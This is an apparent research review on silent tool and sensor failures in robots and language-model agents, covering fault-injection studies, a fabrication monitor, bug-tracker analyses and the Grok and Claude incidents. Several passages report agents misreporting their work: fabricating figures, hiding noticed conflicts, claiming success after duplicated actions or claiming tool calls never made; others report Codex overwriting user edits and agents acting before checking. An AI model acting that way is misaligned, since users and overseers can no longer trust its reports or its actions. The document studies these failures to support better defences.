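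Delay is difficult to simulate consistently. *Homeward* (2026) reports that acting on pictures 0.25 seconds old lowered the success rates of unmodified models by 15 to 48 percentage points, but Liu and Thapa Magar found that a 0.4-second delay lowered π0.5's by only five points at the normal camera angle. The *Homeward* tests used altered camera views, which probably explains part of the difference. The robots in those tests also started each late plan from the beginning, repeating movements they had already made, while Liu and Thapa Magar's robot skipped the outdated part. A result for a 0.25-second delay therefore means little unless the testers explain what the robot does with a late plan.

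Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) built another simulator, FailBench, which is designed to measure the consequences of failures in sensors, joints, grippers and power supplies. In *Failing Gracefully*, they estimate the harm from a failure by multiplying the probability that the robot hits something by a severity score. A planner can then choose a slightly longer path that keeps a heavy object away from a fragile one. The designer chooses the severity scores, so the result depends on a judgement about what matters as well as on physics.

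So far, Nguyen and colleagues have tested this estimate only on dropped objects, along four paths with 60 simulated runs each. It correctly identified the safest and most harmful paths but reversed the other two. For the most harmful path, the average harm in the simulation was 13 times the estimate. The robot dropped its object in only about a quarter of the runs, so each average is based on roughly 15 drops. The estimate still needs testing on the sensor faults in FailBench, such as drift and dropout.

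### From simulated arms to real ones

In Suh and colleagues' block-in-bowl trials, the real WidowX arm failed every time when the image from its wrist camera was black or frozen. As in the simulation, faults in the scene camera caused fewer failures, and a frozen image caused more than a black one.

The size of the effects differed a lot between simulation and the real arm. With a black scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of simulated episodes but in nine of ten real trials. With a frozen scene camera, it succeeded in 5.8% of simulated episodes and five of ten real trials. Without position readings, the real arm failed every trial with either scene-camera fault, so the readings helped the real arm far more than the simulated arm.

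Tests on another real arm gave almost the opposite result. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for visual faults, includes tests of π0.5 on a Franka arm. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5 succeeded in none of ten trials of a pick-and-place task and one of ten trials of a simpler box-moving task. When the scene camera lagged by one planning cycle, it succeeded in only two of ten pick-and-place trials but in all ten trials of the simpler task. The two experiments used different arms, tasks and training data, so the results don't show which difference mattered. They do rule out a general claim that π0.5 can work without a scene camera.

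The extreme joint movements in the simulation did not consistently appear on the WidowX either. One likely reason is that its control software limited the size of each movement and kept the joints away from their physical limits. Like the limits on the A330's flight computers, this protection works even when the false input goes undetected. A simulation without such limits may exaggerate the danger to a robot that has them, though it may reasonably estimate the danger to a robot without them.

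Simulated tasks can also make robots look better than they are. In the LIBERO-VPro simulations, π0.5 had partly memorised where objects usually are. It succeeded in 93% of episodes in which the testers covered part or all of the target object for some of the time. When they moved the target and put a different object in its usual place, success fell to 22%, and the robot often went for the wrong object. In a real kitchen, where people move things, a robot could not rely on such a memory when its camera failed.

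None of these experiments measures how often cameras freeze in workplaces. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between people and robots in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60%, but we can't tell from that category how many began with a bad camera image. The trials also used bowls and blocks, so a shift of 2 cm is only a proxy for an injury. To estimate the risk from a frozen wrist camera, a factory would need to know how often the camera freezes per hour of work and how quickly the arm is stopped. Stopping it quickly should help a great deal, because the arm still moves almost normally for the first second. Software that notices a repeated frame within a few tenths of a second could probably stop the arm before it hits anything.

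## Experiments that give language-model agents faulty tools

A search engine or calculator can fail silently, much as a robot's camera can. Researchers can inject these faults more easily than camera faults, because tools return text that a program can rewrite before the model reads it. They can also ask the model the same question without any tool, which shows whether the false output replaced an answer the model would have gotten right by itself.

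### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the experiment, in which five models were given 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a faulty calculator's output. The calculator changed a digit, added or dropped digits, or reversed the sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it, and their accuracy fell as much as 47% below the best they achieved without a calculator.

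A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. In a simpler test, the models only had to accept or reject each output, and half of the outputs were correct. GPT-4 judged 92% of them correctly without a warning. Smaller models overreacted to warnings and rejected many correct outputs. All five models caught far fewer errors when the right answer was above a million.

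Sun and colleagues also tested two models on the outputs of a simulated household robot's software, such as an object detector that labelled a tomato as an apple. The models did much worse on these outputs than GPT-4 had with the calculator. All these models are now old, and they judged one output at a time. In the 2026 experiments, agents call the tools themselves and often have to keep working towards a goal.

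### How often agents repeat a false return

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with a web search, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent (a second language model that summarised documents). They took correct tool outputs and changed only the content that mattered to the answer.

The adoption rate measures how often the agent's final answer contains the false content when a tool has returned it. The override rate measures the same thing, but only for questions the model answers correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

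When asked which animal first orbited the Earth, all 14 models correctly answered Laika without a search tool. Yang and colleagues then rewrote the search results to name Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never orbited, and several models gave that answer instead. Each such answer counts towards both rates, because the model repeated a false search result and abandoned the correct answer it had given without the tool. If a model had not answered correctly without the tool, its answer of Albert II would have counted only towards the adoption rate.

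| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These figures are for plausible errors. When the search results gave an absurd answer, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the adoption rate fell to 12.6%, so the agents did some checking.

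Agents adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly, which makes sense because a model can't know from memory whether a country has changed its chancellor since its training ended. But the override rate stayed above one half even for facts that never change. Based on the averages in the table, agents adopted the false result on roughly 80% of the questions they couldn't answer alone.

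False output from the code tool should have been easier to catch, since each problem was a single operation such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems without a tool, yet adopted the false output on 49% to 60% of those they could solve. Another model, Muse Glimmer-30B, did so on only 4.7%. When six models received the same false numbers from the user instead of from the code tool, their average adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap. There was no such drop when the user supplied false search results.

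Yang and colleagues tested four frontier models separately on some of the search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the plausible false answers, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models, but the question set was different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Errors also accumulate when a task needs several tools. In one test, six models had to look up a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. They got more than 98% of the tasks right when both tools returned correct values, but only 20% to 26% when both returned false ones.

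### Noticing an error and acting on it

An agent that repeats a false value may have missed the error, or noticed it and carried on. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested whether agents noticed faults during tasks with several steps, such as booking travel or trading shares. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the silent fault, the software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

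Agents detected 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of silent ones, but their false-alarm rate was 26.8%. If that rate was the same whatever the fault, correcting for false alarms would lower the detection rates to about 88% and 44%. Detection rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of each other, although each fault required a different response, so the agents seem to have reacted mainly to the error message.

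The models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Qwen3, which were older and mostly small or mid-sized by late 2026 standards. Half were versions that reason at length before answering. Compared with their counterparts, the reasoning versions detected faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. They recovered about equally often.

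Silent faults had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems. Trials with a silent fault ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. But this measure covers only what the agent changed, so it misses errors such as reading a false account balance and reporting it to the user.

The study also judged noticing from what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. Yang and colleagues found evidence that this happens often. They read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the final answer repeated a false code output. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs, and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search result or code output warned the user. Excluding Muse, which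 warned far more often than the others, the figure was 1.5%.

### Invented results and missing data

Agents may also make up a result when a tool doesn't provide one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and then broke one of the tools. Over 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended in what the paper calls fabrication, a confident answer that was wrong or unsupported. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often and Llama-3.1-8B most often.

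The type of fault affected how often agents fabricated more than the choice of model did. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs in which the tool returned only part of the data and in 15.3% of runs in which it denied permission. To test whether what the tool returned caused this difference, the researchers broke the same tool at the same point and varied only its response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a denial.

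"Fabrication" is a broad label for these cases. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Its sum was right for the rows it had, so it didn't invent the figure. An agent that reports a figure after a permission error is more likely to have invented it.

Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, versus 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This counts against the idea that agents make things up after running out of options. When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated it at most once in 91% of runs, so they usually accepted the first data they received.

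#### A second model as a monitor

The researchers then added a monitor that uses the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks that the main figures appear somewhere in what the tools returned, and recalculates totals and averages from the rows. Sonnet checks only whether the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

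The results depended on how the work was split between code and model. An earlier version asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. The final version reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also fabricated less often, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

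The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Partial data comes without an error message, so the monitor did not intervene in 224 of 324 such runs. The check on totals doesn't help either, because $32,000 is the correct total of the rows the agent received. The monitor would need independent information to catch this error, such as how many rows the table should contain.

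### When false feedback is worse than none

An agent's accuracy can fall after a tool breaks and still be higher than it would be without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared having a faulty tool with having no help from one. Its agents searched a small encyclopedia that returned true results, misleading results or no evidence, while the prompt and available actions stayed the same. They answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several pages, and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely the words of their answers matched the correct ones. They also judged whether claims from FEVER were true, and were scored on the percentage they got right.

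| Model and test | True results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

In every case, misleading results were much worse than none. We can use these scores to estimate how often a search tool can mislead an agent before the agent would do better without it, assuming the tool misleads throughout some questions and works perfectly on the rest. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B would benefit from the tool unless it misled on more than 56% of questions. For GPT-4o, the limit would be only 21%, because the model already knows more and has less to gain from the tool. A more capable model may therefore need a more reliable tool, although two old models are weak evidence for a general rule.

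A single false result did far less damage. When only the first search returned a false result, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, close to its normal 44.8. A tool that stays broken is more dangerous because further searches add to the error.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that ran each query twice and passed on a result only if the two results largely agreed. It never let a false result through, but it improved Qwen2.5-7B's score by at most 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8. After the filter rejects a result, the agent has to rely on its own knowledge, and Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 without search results.

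The filter also appears to have rejected many true results. When 70% of results were false, it accepted 8% of all results, close to the 9% (0.3 × 0.3) expected if it accepted a result only when two independent copies were both true. A real tool with a corrupted database would probably return the same false result twice, and the filter would accept it, just as two sensors in the same fog can give the same wrong reading.

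A tool's false report can even outweigh the evidence in an image. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave a vision-language model a picture of an object along with a false report that a detector had found no such object. The model's probability that the object was visible was 0.142, compared with 0.993 when the report was accurate. Instructing the model to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised that probability only to 0.461.

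Liu and colleagues' remedy is a small program that decides whether each proposed tool call is worth making. It cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 with little change in accuracy. The program mainly saves money, because it learns which calls tend to be useful but cannot directly detect that a tool has just broken.

### Actions that succeed but return an error

A tool can also do what the agent asked and then report an error. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card and the payment goes through, but the reply gets lost and the agent sees a timeout. If it tries again, the customer pays twice. But if the first charge had failed and the agent didn't retry, the company wouldn't get paid. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that a timed-out request may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without yet being visible. If the agent looks for the charge and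 finds nothing, it still can't tell which of these is true.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added tool errors to tasks in simulated apps. Weaker models then failed 34% of the tasks they had previously completed. In one run, a model checked whether its action had taken effect before retrying, but in another run the same model retried without checking.

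#### Verify before retry

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, moved this check out of the model and into the harness. Their software works as follows:

1. It sends the action with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat of the same request.
2. If the service clearly reports success or failure, the software passes that on to the agent.
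3. If the outcome is unclear, the software waits and then checks the result directly, for example by reading whether the customer's account is now active.
4. If the action took effect, it reports success and does not retry.
5. If the action did not take effect, it sends the request again with the same key.
6. If it still can't tell, it waits and checks again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The check has to cover everything the action was supposed to do. For example, finding an invoice in a database isn't enough, because it may lack an amount.

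In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the software reduced the share of runs with duplicated actions from 72% to 20%. The 72% overstates the problem because the comparison agent was instructed in its prompt to retry without checking. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full method, with duplicates in 20% of runs compared with 28% for the full method. The check therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, though the experiment used only one model and two tasks.

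#### Where checking stops working

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated episodes. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, frontier models instructed to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they first checked whether it had taken effect. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. The frontier models' actions were duplicated in 56% of episodes when the request was still in progress as they checked, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

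Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. When an agent sees a timeout and then finds no charge, the request may have failed for good, or it may go through an hour later. The agent can't tell which until the hour is up. If its policy is to finish the job within ten minutes whenever the request has failed, it will also send a second request when the first is only late, and the customer will pay twice. Waiting solves this only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

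Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions because the service carries out only one request per key. When every action accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the episodes that still had duplicates, the agent had left out the key on its first attempt or changed it before retrying. The choice of harness made little difference overall, but automatic retries that the model couldn't see cut the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

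An idempotency key prevents a second charge but doesn't show whether the first one went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested blocking duplicates separately from checking the outcome after a crash. Software that only blocked duplicates repeated no actions in 100 trials but left the outcome uncertain in all of them. When it also checked, it resolved the outcome in all 100.

*RetryBench* notes that tests that count only duplicated actions would favour an agent that never retries. Tests that check only the final state would reward a reckless retry that happened to work. Testers also cannot rely on the agents' own reports, because in 90% of Li's episodes with a duplicated action, the agent reported that the task was complete.

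### Prompts, labels and training

Studies disagree about whether it helps to tell agents to check their tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after each tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of silent faults with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models, and all three reduced how often the models accepted false tool results.

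| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare returns with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The comparison instruction also lowered accuracy when the tools worked, from 94.2% to 90.9% for search. The instruction to make more calls is the better default because it did not lower accuracy when the tools worked.

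The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted false final answers, whereas the other study counted comments about a problem. Yang and colleagues also told agents what to do about a conflict and gave them shorter tasks. The other study's null result is also imprecise. Judging from its reported statistics, the check could have improved detection across all faults by up to about 5 points in one version of the model and 8 in the other, similar to many of the gains in the table.

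Other results suggest that instructions are more useful for helping agents respond to problems they can see than for helping them find problems. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* added an instruction never to invent values. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after permission errors but rose from 38% to 40% with partial data. When Zhang and colleagues warned agents that tools might be unreliable, scores rose by only 1.4 to 5.7 points.

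It is also unclear whether longer reasoning helps. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, but the reasoning models in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* noticed fewer faults. These findings can both be true because the first experiment removed reasoning from the same model, while the second compared models with different training.

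Labels are another option. When Yang and colleagues marked false search results as having low reliability and told the agents to take the labels into account, adoption fell only from 75.4% to 70.3%. A provider can also attach such a label only if it suspects the result is wrong, and with a silent fault it often doesn't.

Yang and colleagues also tried several standard training methods on open models, but these did little more to reduce adoption of faulty results. The largest reduction was 4.7 points, and the model that showed it also became slightly less accurate when the tool's results were correct.

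### When trusting a tool is reasonable

A model can reason well and still have a high override rate. Suppose a model solves 93% of arithmetic problems unaided, and its calculator is right 99.9% of the time. When only one is right, it is the calculator about 98.7% of the time, so the model should usually defer to it. If the calculator were right only 90% of the time, the model should trust its own answer instead. In the main tests, Yang and colleagues falsified the relevant tool outputs without telling the agents how reliable the tools were, so a policy that works well with ordinary tools would score badly. The right level of trust depends on how often tools fail in deployment, which none of these experiments measures.

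Some tool outputs are recognizably wrong, even when the tool has been reliable. For example, a calculator might return a negative product for two positive numbers, or a tool might return "11" when asked to name a chancellor. An agent that repeats such an output has reasoned poorly about it.

An agent that works out the correct value and then gives the user the false one has less excuse, because it could have added a one-sentence warning. There is also evidence of such conflicts inside the models. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models just after a code tool had returned a result. The classifiers separated true from false results almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah and colleagues count a reason for harm as intrinsic if it shows up in the network's internal activity, so by their standard some of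 these errors may be the model's own. But the classifiers may have picked up on unusual-looking numbers, and the models may not have been using that information.

How much an agent should check before acting also depends on the stakes. It can reasonably repeat a search result in casual conversation without checking it, but it should confirm that a backup exists before it deletes the originals. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether agents gather the necessary evidence before they act, for example by confirming that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. Although the tools worked normally in the main test, when agents acted in tasks that called for a single action, they did so too early in 37% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and harness. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the range was 39% to 50%. Better tools would not fix this, because the agents could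 already have obtained the evidence.

Lin and colleagues then made a decisive record unavailable to three other models, which still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Oddly, the models acted much less often when the requester said that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. That claim contradicted what the tools returned, so agents may respond more readily to a contradiction than to missing information. This would also fit the sales example, in which nothing in the half-empty table contradicted the agent's total.

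## Records of interface failures in deployed agents

Bug reports, incident logs and company post-mortems can show which faults arise on their own, unlike experiments in which researchers choose a fault and inject it. But these records cover only failures that somebody noticed and decided to write up. The writers often built the system, and they may prefer one explanation to another.

### Bugs that need both a model and a harness

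Chen and colleagues searched the public bug trackers of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. They looked for bugs that appear only when harness code mishandles a particular response from the model. They filtered 32,373 reports down to 3,037 that described a bug, involved a call to a model and had attracted enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read these and found 255 bugs of this kind, or 8.4%.

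In one report, the model in Gemini-CLI used backticks, the marks programmers put around names in code, in its description of a code change. The harness passed the description to the command line, which runs anything between backticks as a command, so those words vanished from the saved description. The model's text was valid and the harness would have handled most other descriptions correctly, so testing either one alone could easily have missed the bug.

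In another case, Codex started a sub-agent and gave it a copy of the main agent's conversation, followed by a note saying that the next message would contain the sub-agent's own task. The sub-agent ignored the note, behaved like the main agent and started more sub-agents. Either a model that followed the note or a harness that left out the copied conversation would have prevented this.

In 108 of the 255 reports, the agent seemed to work normally but its result was wrong. The other reports described crashes (71), raw error messages instead of an answer (34), repeated attempts at the same step (33) and agents that stopped responding (9). Silent errors are probably more common than these figures suggest, because users report only the errors they notice.

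Whether a fault is obvious or silent depends partly on the harness. When a model gave a tool an argument the software couldn't handle, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports. CrewAI usually displayed a raw error message. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so it could try again, and in 13 of 29 reports the agent got stuck in a loop.

Errors were usually silent when the model ignored an instruction (54 of 67 reports) or made a false claim about what it had done or seen (18 of 20), because the harness handled the text as normal output. Codex once reported that it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. This was the model's error, since no tool had returned anything false, but the harness could have caught it by comparing the claim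 with its log.

### Disagreements over the fix

In 168 of the 255 reports, users complained about the harness or submitted code to change it, while in only seven did they blame the model alone. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases and attributed the problem to the model in 39. In 116 they joined the discussion without settling where the fix belonged, and in 38 they never responded.

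The selection method exaggerates how often users proposed code. For LangChain and CrewAI, which supplied 83 of the 255 reports, Chen and colleagues kept only reports with a linked code change. Users also have a practical reason to focus on the harness. They can edit all four harnesses, which are open source, but they usually can't retrain the model.

Users and developers directly disagreed in only 19 reports, where users asked for a harness fix but developers assigned the problem to the model. In one, Codex overwrote a user's edits without asking. The user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before applying the model's edits, but an OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

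In another case, Codex wrote that it was continuing to work although its turn had ended. A user asked for a notification whenever a run stopped unexpectedly, and a developer answered that little could be done except train the model better. The user's request still seems reasonable, even if the developer was right about the cause, because the harness can detect the end of a turn whatever the model has written.

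Developers accepted harness changes most often for malformed tool arguments (22) and output in the wrong format (18). A program can check both against a fixed rule, but it can't easily check for an ignored instruction that way. Where a failure was fixed is therefore weak evidence of where it came from, and studies that assign blame need to test the source and the fix separately.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

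Bug trackers rarely show how long a fault went unnoticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives this information for a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a nightly digest of saved notes, and sends the results through messaging apps. Wu protected it with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents, about one every two and a half days, in which the assistant failed while every automated indicator looked normal. Some failures went unnoticed for hours, and the longest for 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

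| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 | A text tool on macOS stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for a week |
| Wrong assumptions about files or inputs | 4 | Software looked for a file in three places, but the file was in a fourth |
| Errors hidden or stripped of their cause | 5 | An exhausted free quota reached the user as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
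| Errors turned into false content | 4 | A failed request became a report on an industry crisis |
| Skipped operating steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The false report on an industry crisis came from a nightly job that looked for themes across about 290 notes:

1. A malformed character in some collected text interrupted the software while it was writing a request to a language model.
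2. The server received an incomplete request and returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed this error to the same output stream that carried the job's results.
4. The next program read the stream and stored the error messages as if they were findings from the notes.
5. A language model, which had instructions to find themes across the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and no such crisis had happened.
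6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important repair added three characters to the code so that log messages went to a separate stream. Without the error messages, the model would have had no crisis to describe, so the interface fault was a necessary cause. But "HTTP Error 400" is recognisably an error message, and a more careful model could have reported that its input was broken, so Wu is too generous in saying that the model behaved exactly as its training had prepared it to. Wu's repairs also included instructions telling the model not to invent facts.

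People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Tests found almost none, partly because a problem caught by a test would not have become a silent failure. Wu's review of the first 15 incidents is more informative. The checks in place before each incident would not have fully caught any of them, but might have given partial warning of two. With the checks Wu added afterwards, the system could block 13 from recurring.

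The checks also protected less than their number suggested, because 67 of them had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu found this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass.

In the 60-day failure, a macOS security restriction blocked both backups to an external drive and several of the programs Wu used to look for the cause. Those programs returned empty results, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. Wu solved this common-cause failure only by consulting the operating system's own log.

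Wu classified the incidents with Anthropic's model Claude, which also drafted the paper, and used no independent reviewers. Wu has published the code and all 22 incident reports, so others can check the counts and challenge the classifications. The assistant has one unusually attentive operator who changes it often, so the incident rate and the 70% figure probably don't apply to a large company's system.

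### Valid responses with missing data

A service can also stay available by returning less information. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that used customer profiles to decide whether to approve requests. When the profile service began timing out occasionally, the software substituted stored or default values. The responses had the correct format but lacked important fields, and the approval rules treated them as complete.

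The system then wrongly approved more requests from one group of users, while its logs showed no failures. Only a comparison of the service's slow periods with changes in the approval decisions revealed the problem. Another system had to respond within 100 to 150 milliseconds, and whenever it was busy, it skipped a step that added information. It met its speed target, but its decisions got worse.

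Pandey recommends labelling each tool response as successful, partial or failed, and tracking the share of partial ones. In a simulation of a failing profile service, this share rose from 4% to 58% while decision accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. Pandey invented the simulation's data, so the simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. The method also depends on recognising partial responses. Software can detect that a profile has no income field, but would need other evidence to detect that the income is two years out of date.

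Pandey doesn't name the systems or publish any data from them, so others can't check how many decisions were wrong. The mechanism is still plausible, since agents in the fault-injection experiments often accepted incomplete data in the same way.

### Grok's extremist posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company said the update was independent of the underlying language model.

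xAI gave more detail in a passage quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly added outdated instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. It remained active for 16 hours, or until about 3 p.m. the next day. That is early evening on the US east coast, which fits reports that xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. The instructions xAI blamed included "You tell it like it is", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

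Outsiders had no good way to tell this fault from a change in the model. On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI also changed Grok's public instructions over the same holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The extremist posts could therefore have come from a changed model, the new public instructions, the hidden update or some combination.

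The posts began soon after the update, which supports xAI's explanation. That they stopped is weaker evidence, because xAI had paused Grok's replies. xAI said it would publish the new system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives before a user's message. But outsiders would need all the old instructions, the posts that Grok was answering and the same version of the model to repeat the comparison.

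Musk's comments complicate the diagnosis because he attributed at least part of the problem to Grok's foundation model, the general model underlying the product. On the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*).

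Both explanations could be true. The update may explain why the posts started on 8 July, while the model's training may explain why a few lines of instructions were enough to produce praise for Hitler. To test the role of training, researchers could give other models the same instructions and posts. If those models declined to praise Hitler, that would suggest Grok's training was partly at fault.

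The outdated instructions also differ from a false sensor reading, because an instruction gives a model a goal. Software delivered them by mistake, which is an interface fault, but they may have given Grok a bad objective. Even if removing them made Grok's behaviour acceptable again, that would not show that its objective was sound while they were active.

### Claude's degraded answers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the software and hardware that ran the models.

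| Bug | Began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | English answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained errors |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | Software sometimes discarded the most probable next token |

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and other software then chooses among the most probable ones. If a model gives "4" a probability of 95% after "2 + 2 =", and the software discards "4", the answer will be wrong because the action channel failed, although the model's calculation was right.

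The compiler bug came from a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour.

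The misconfigured servers are harder to classify. They sometimes assigned high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so the error occurred before the software chose a token. Whether this counts as a fault in the model depends on whether "the model" means the learned parameters alone or the whole calculation that uses them.

#### What outsiders could have checked

Outsiders could have tested whether the model itself had changed by sending the same prompts to Claude through Anthropic and through another company's cloud service. Neither the misconfiguration nor the compiler bug affected other companies' services. If only the answers from Anthropic had been worse, that would have been evidence of a fault in how Anthropic ran the model, unless it had changed the model only on its own service.

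Testers would have needed many requests to be likely to encounter the routing bug. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so 100 independent requests would have given a tester only a 55% chance of encountering it. A user whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to be sent back there, so some testers would have seen the bug repeatedly and others not at all. After a routing change on 29 August, the share of affected requests rose to a peak of 16%. At that rate, 20 independent requests would have given a 97% chance of encountering the bug, though testers would still have had to recognise that the answer was worse.

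Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. According to The Decoder, the team identified the bugs only after many reports from users.

#### How well the evidence supports the diagnosis

Anthropic's diagnosis has better support than xAI's because it explains specific symptoms and why some platforms were unaffected. But Anthropic couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there only as a precaution. Its first diagnosis was also incomplete. On 9 September, the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs, both resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second bug had also affected Claude Opus 3. The full post-mortem on 17 September described three bugs.

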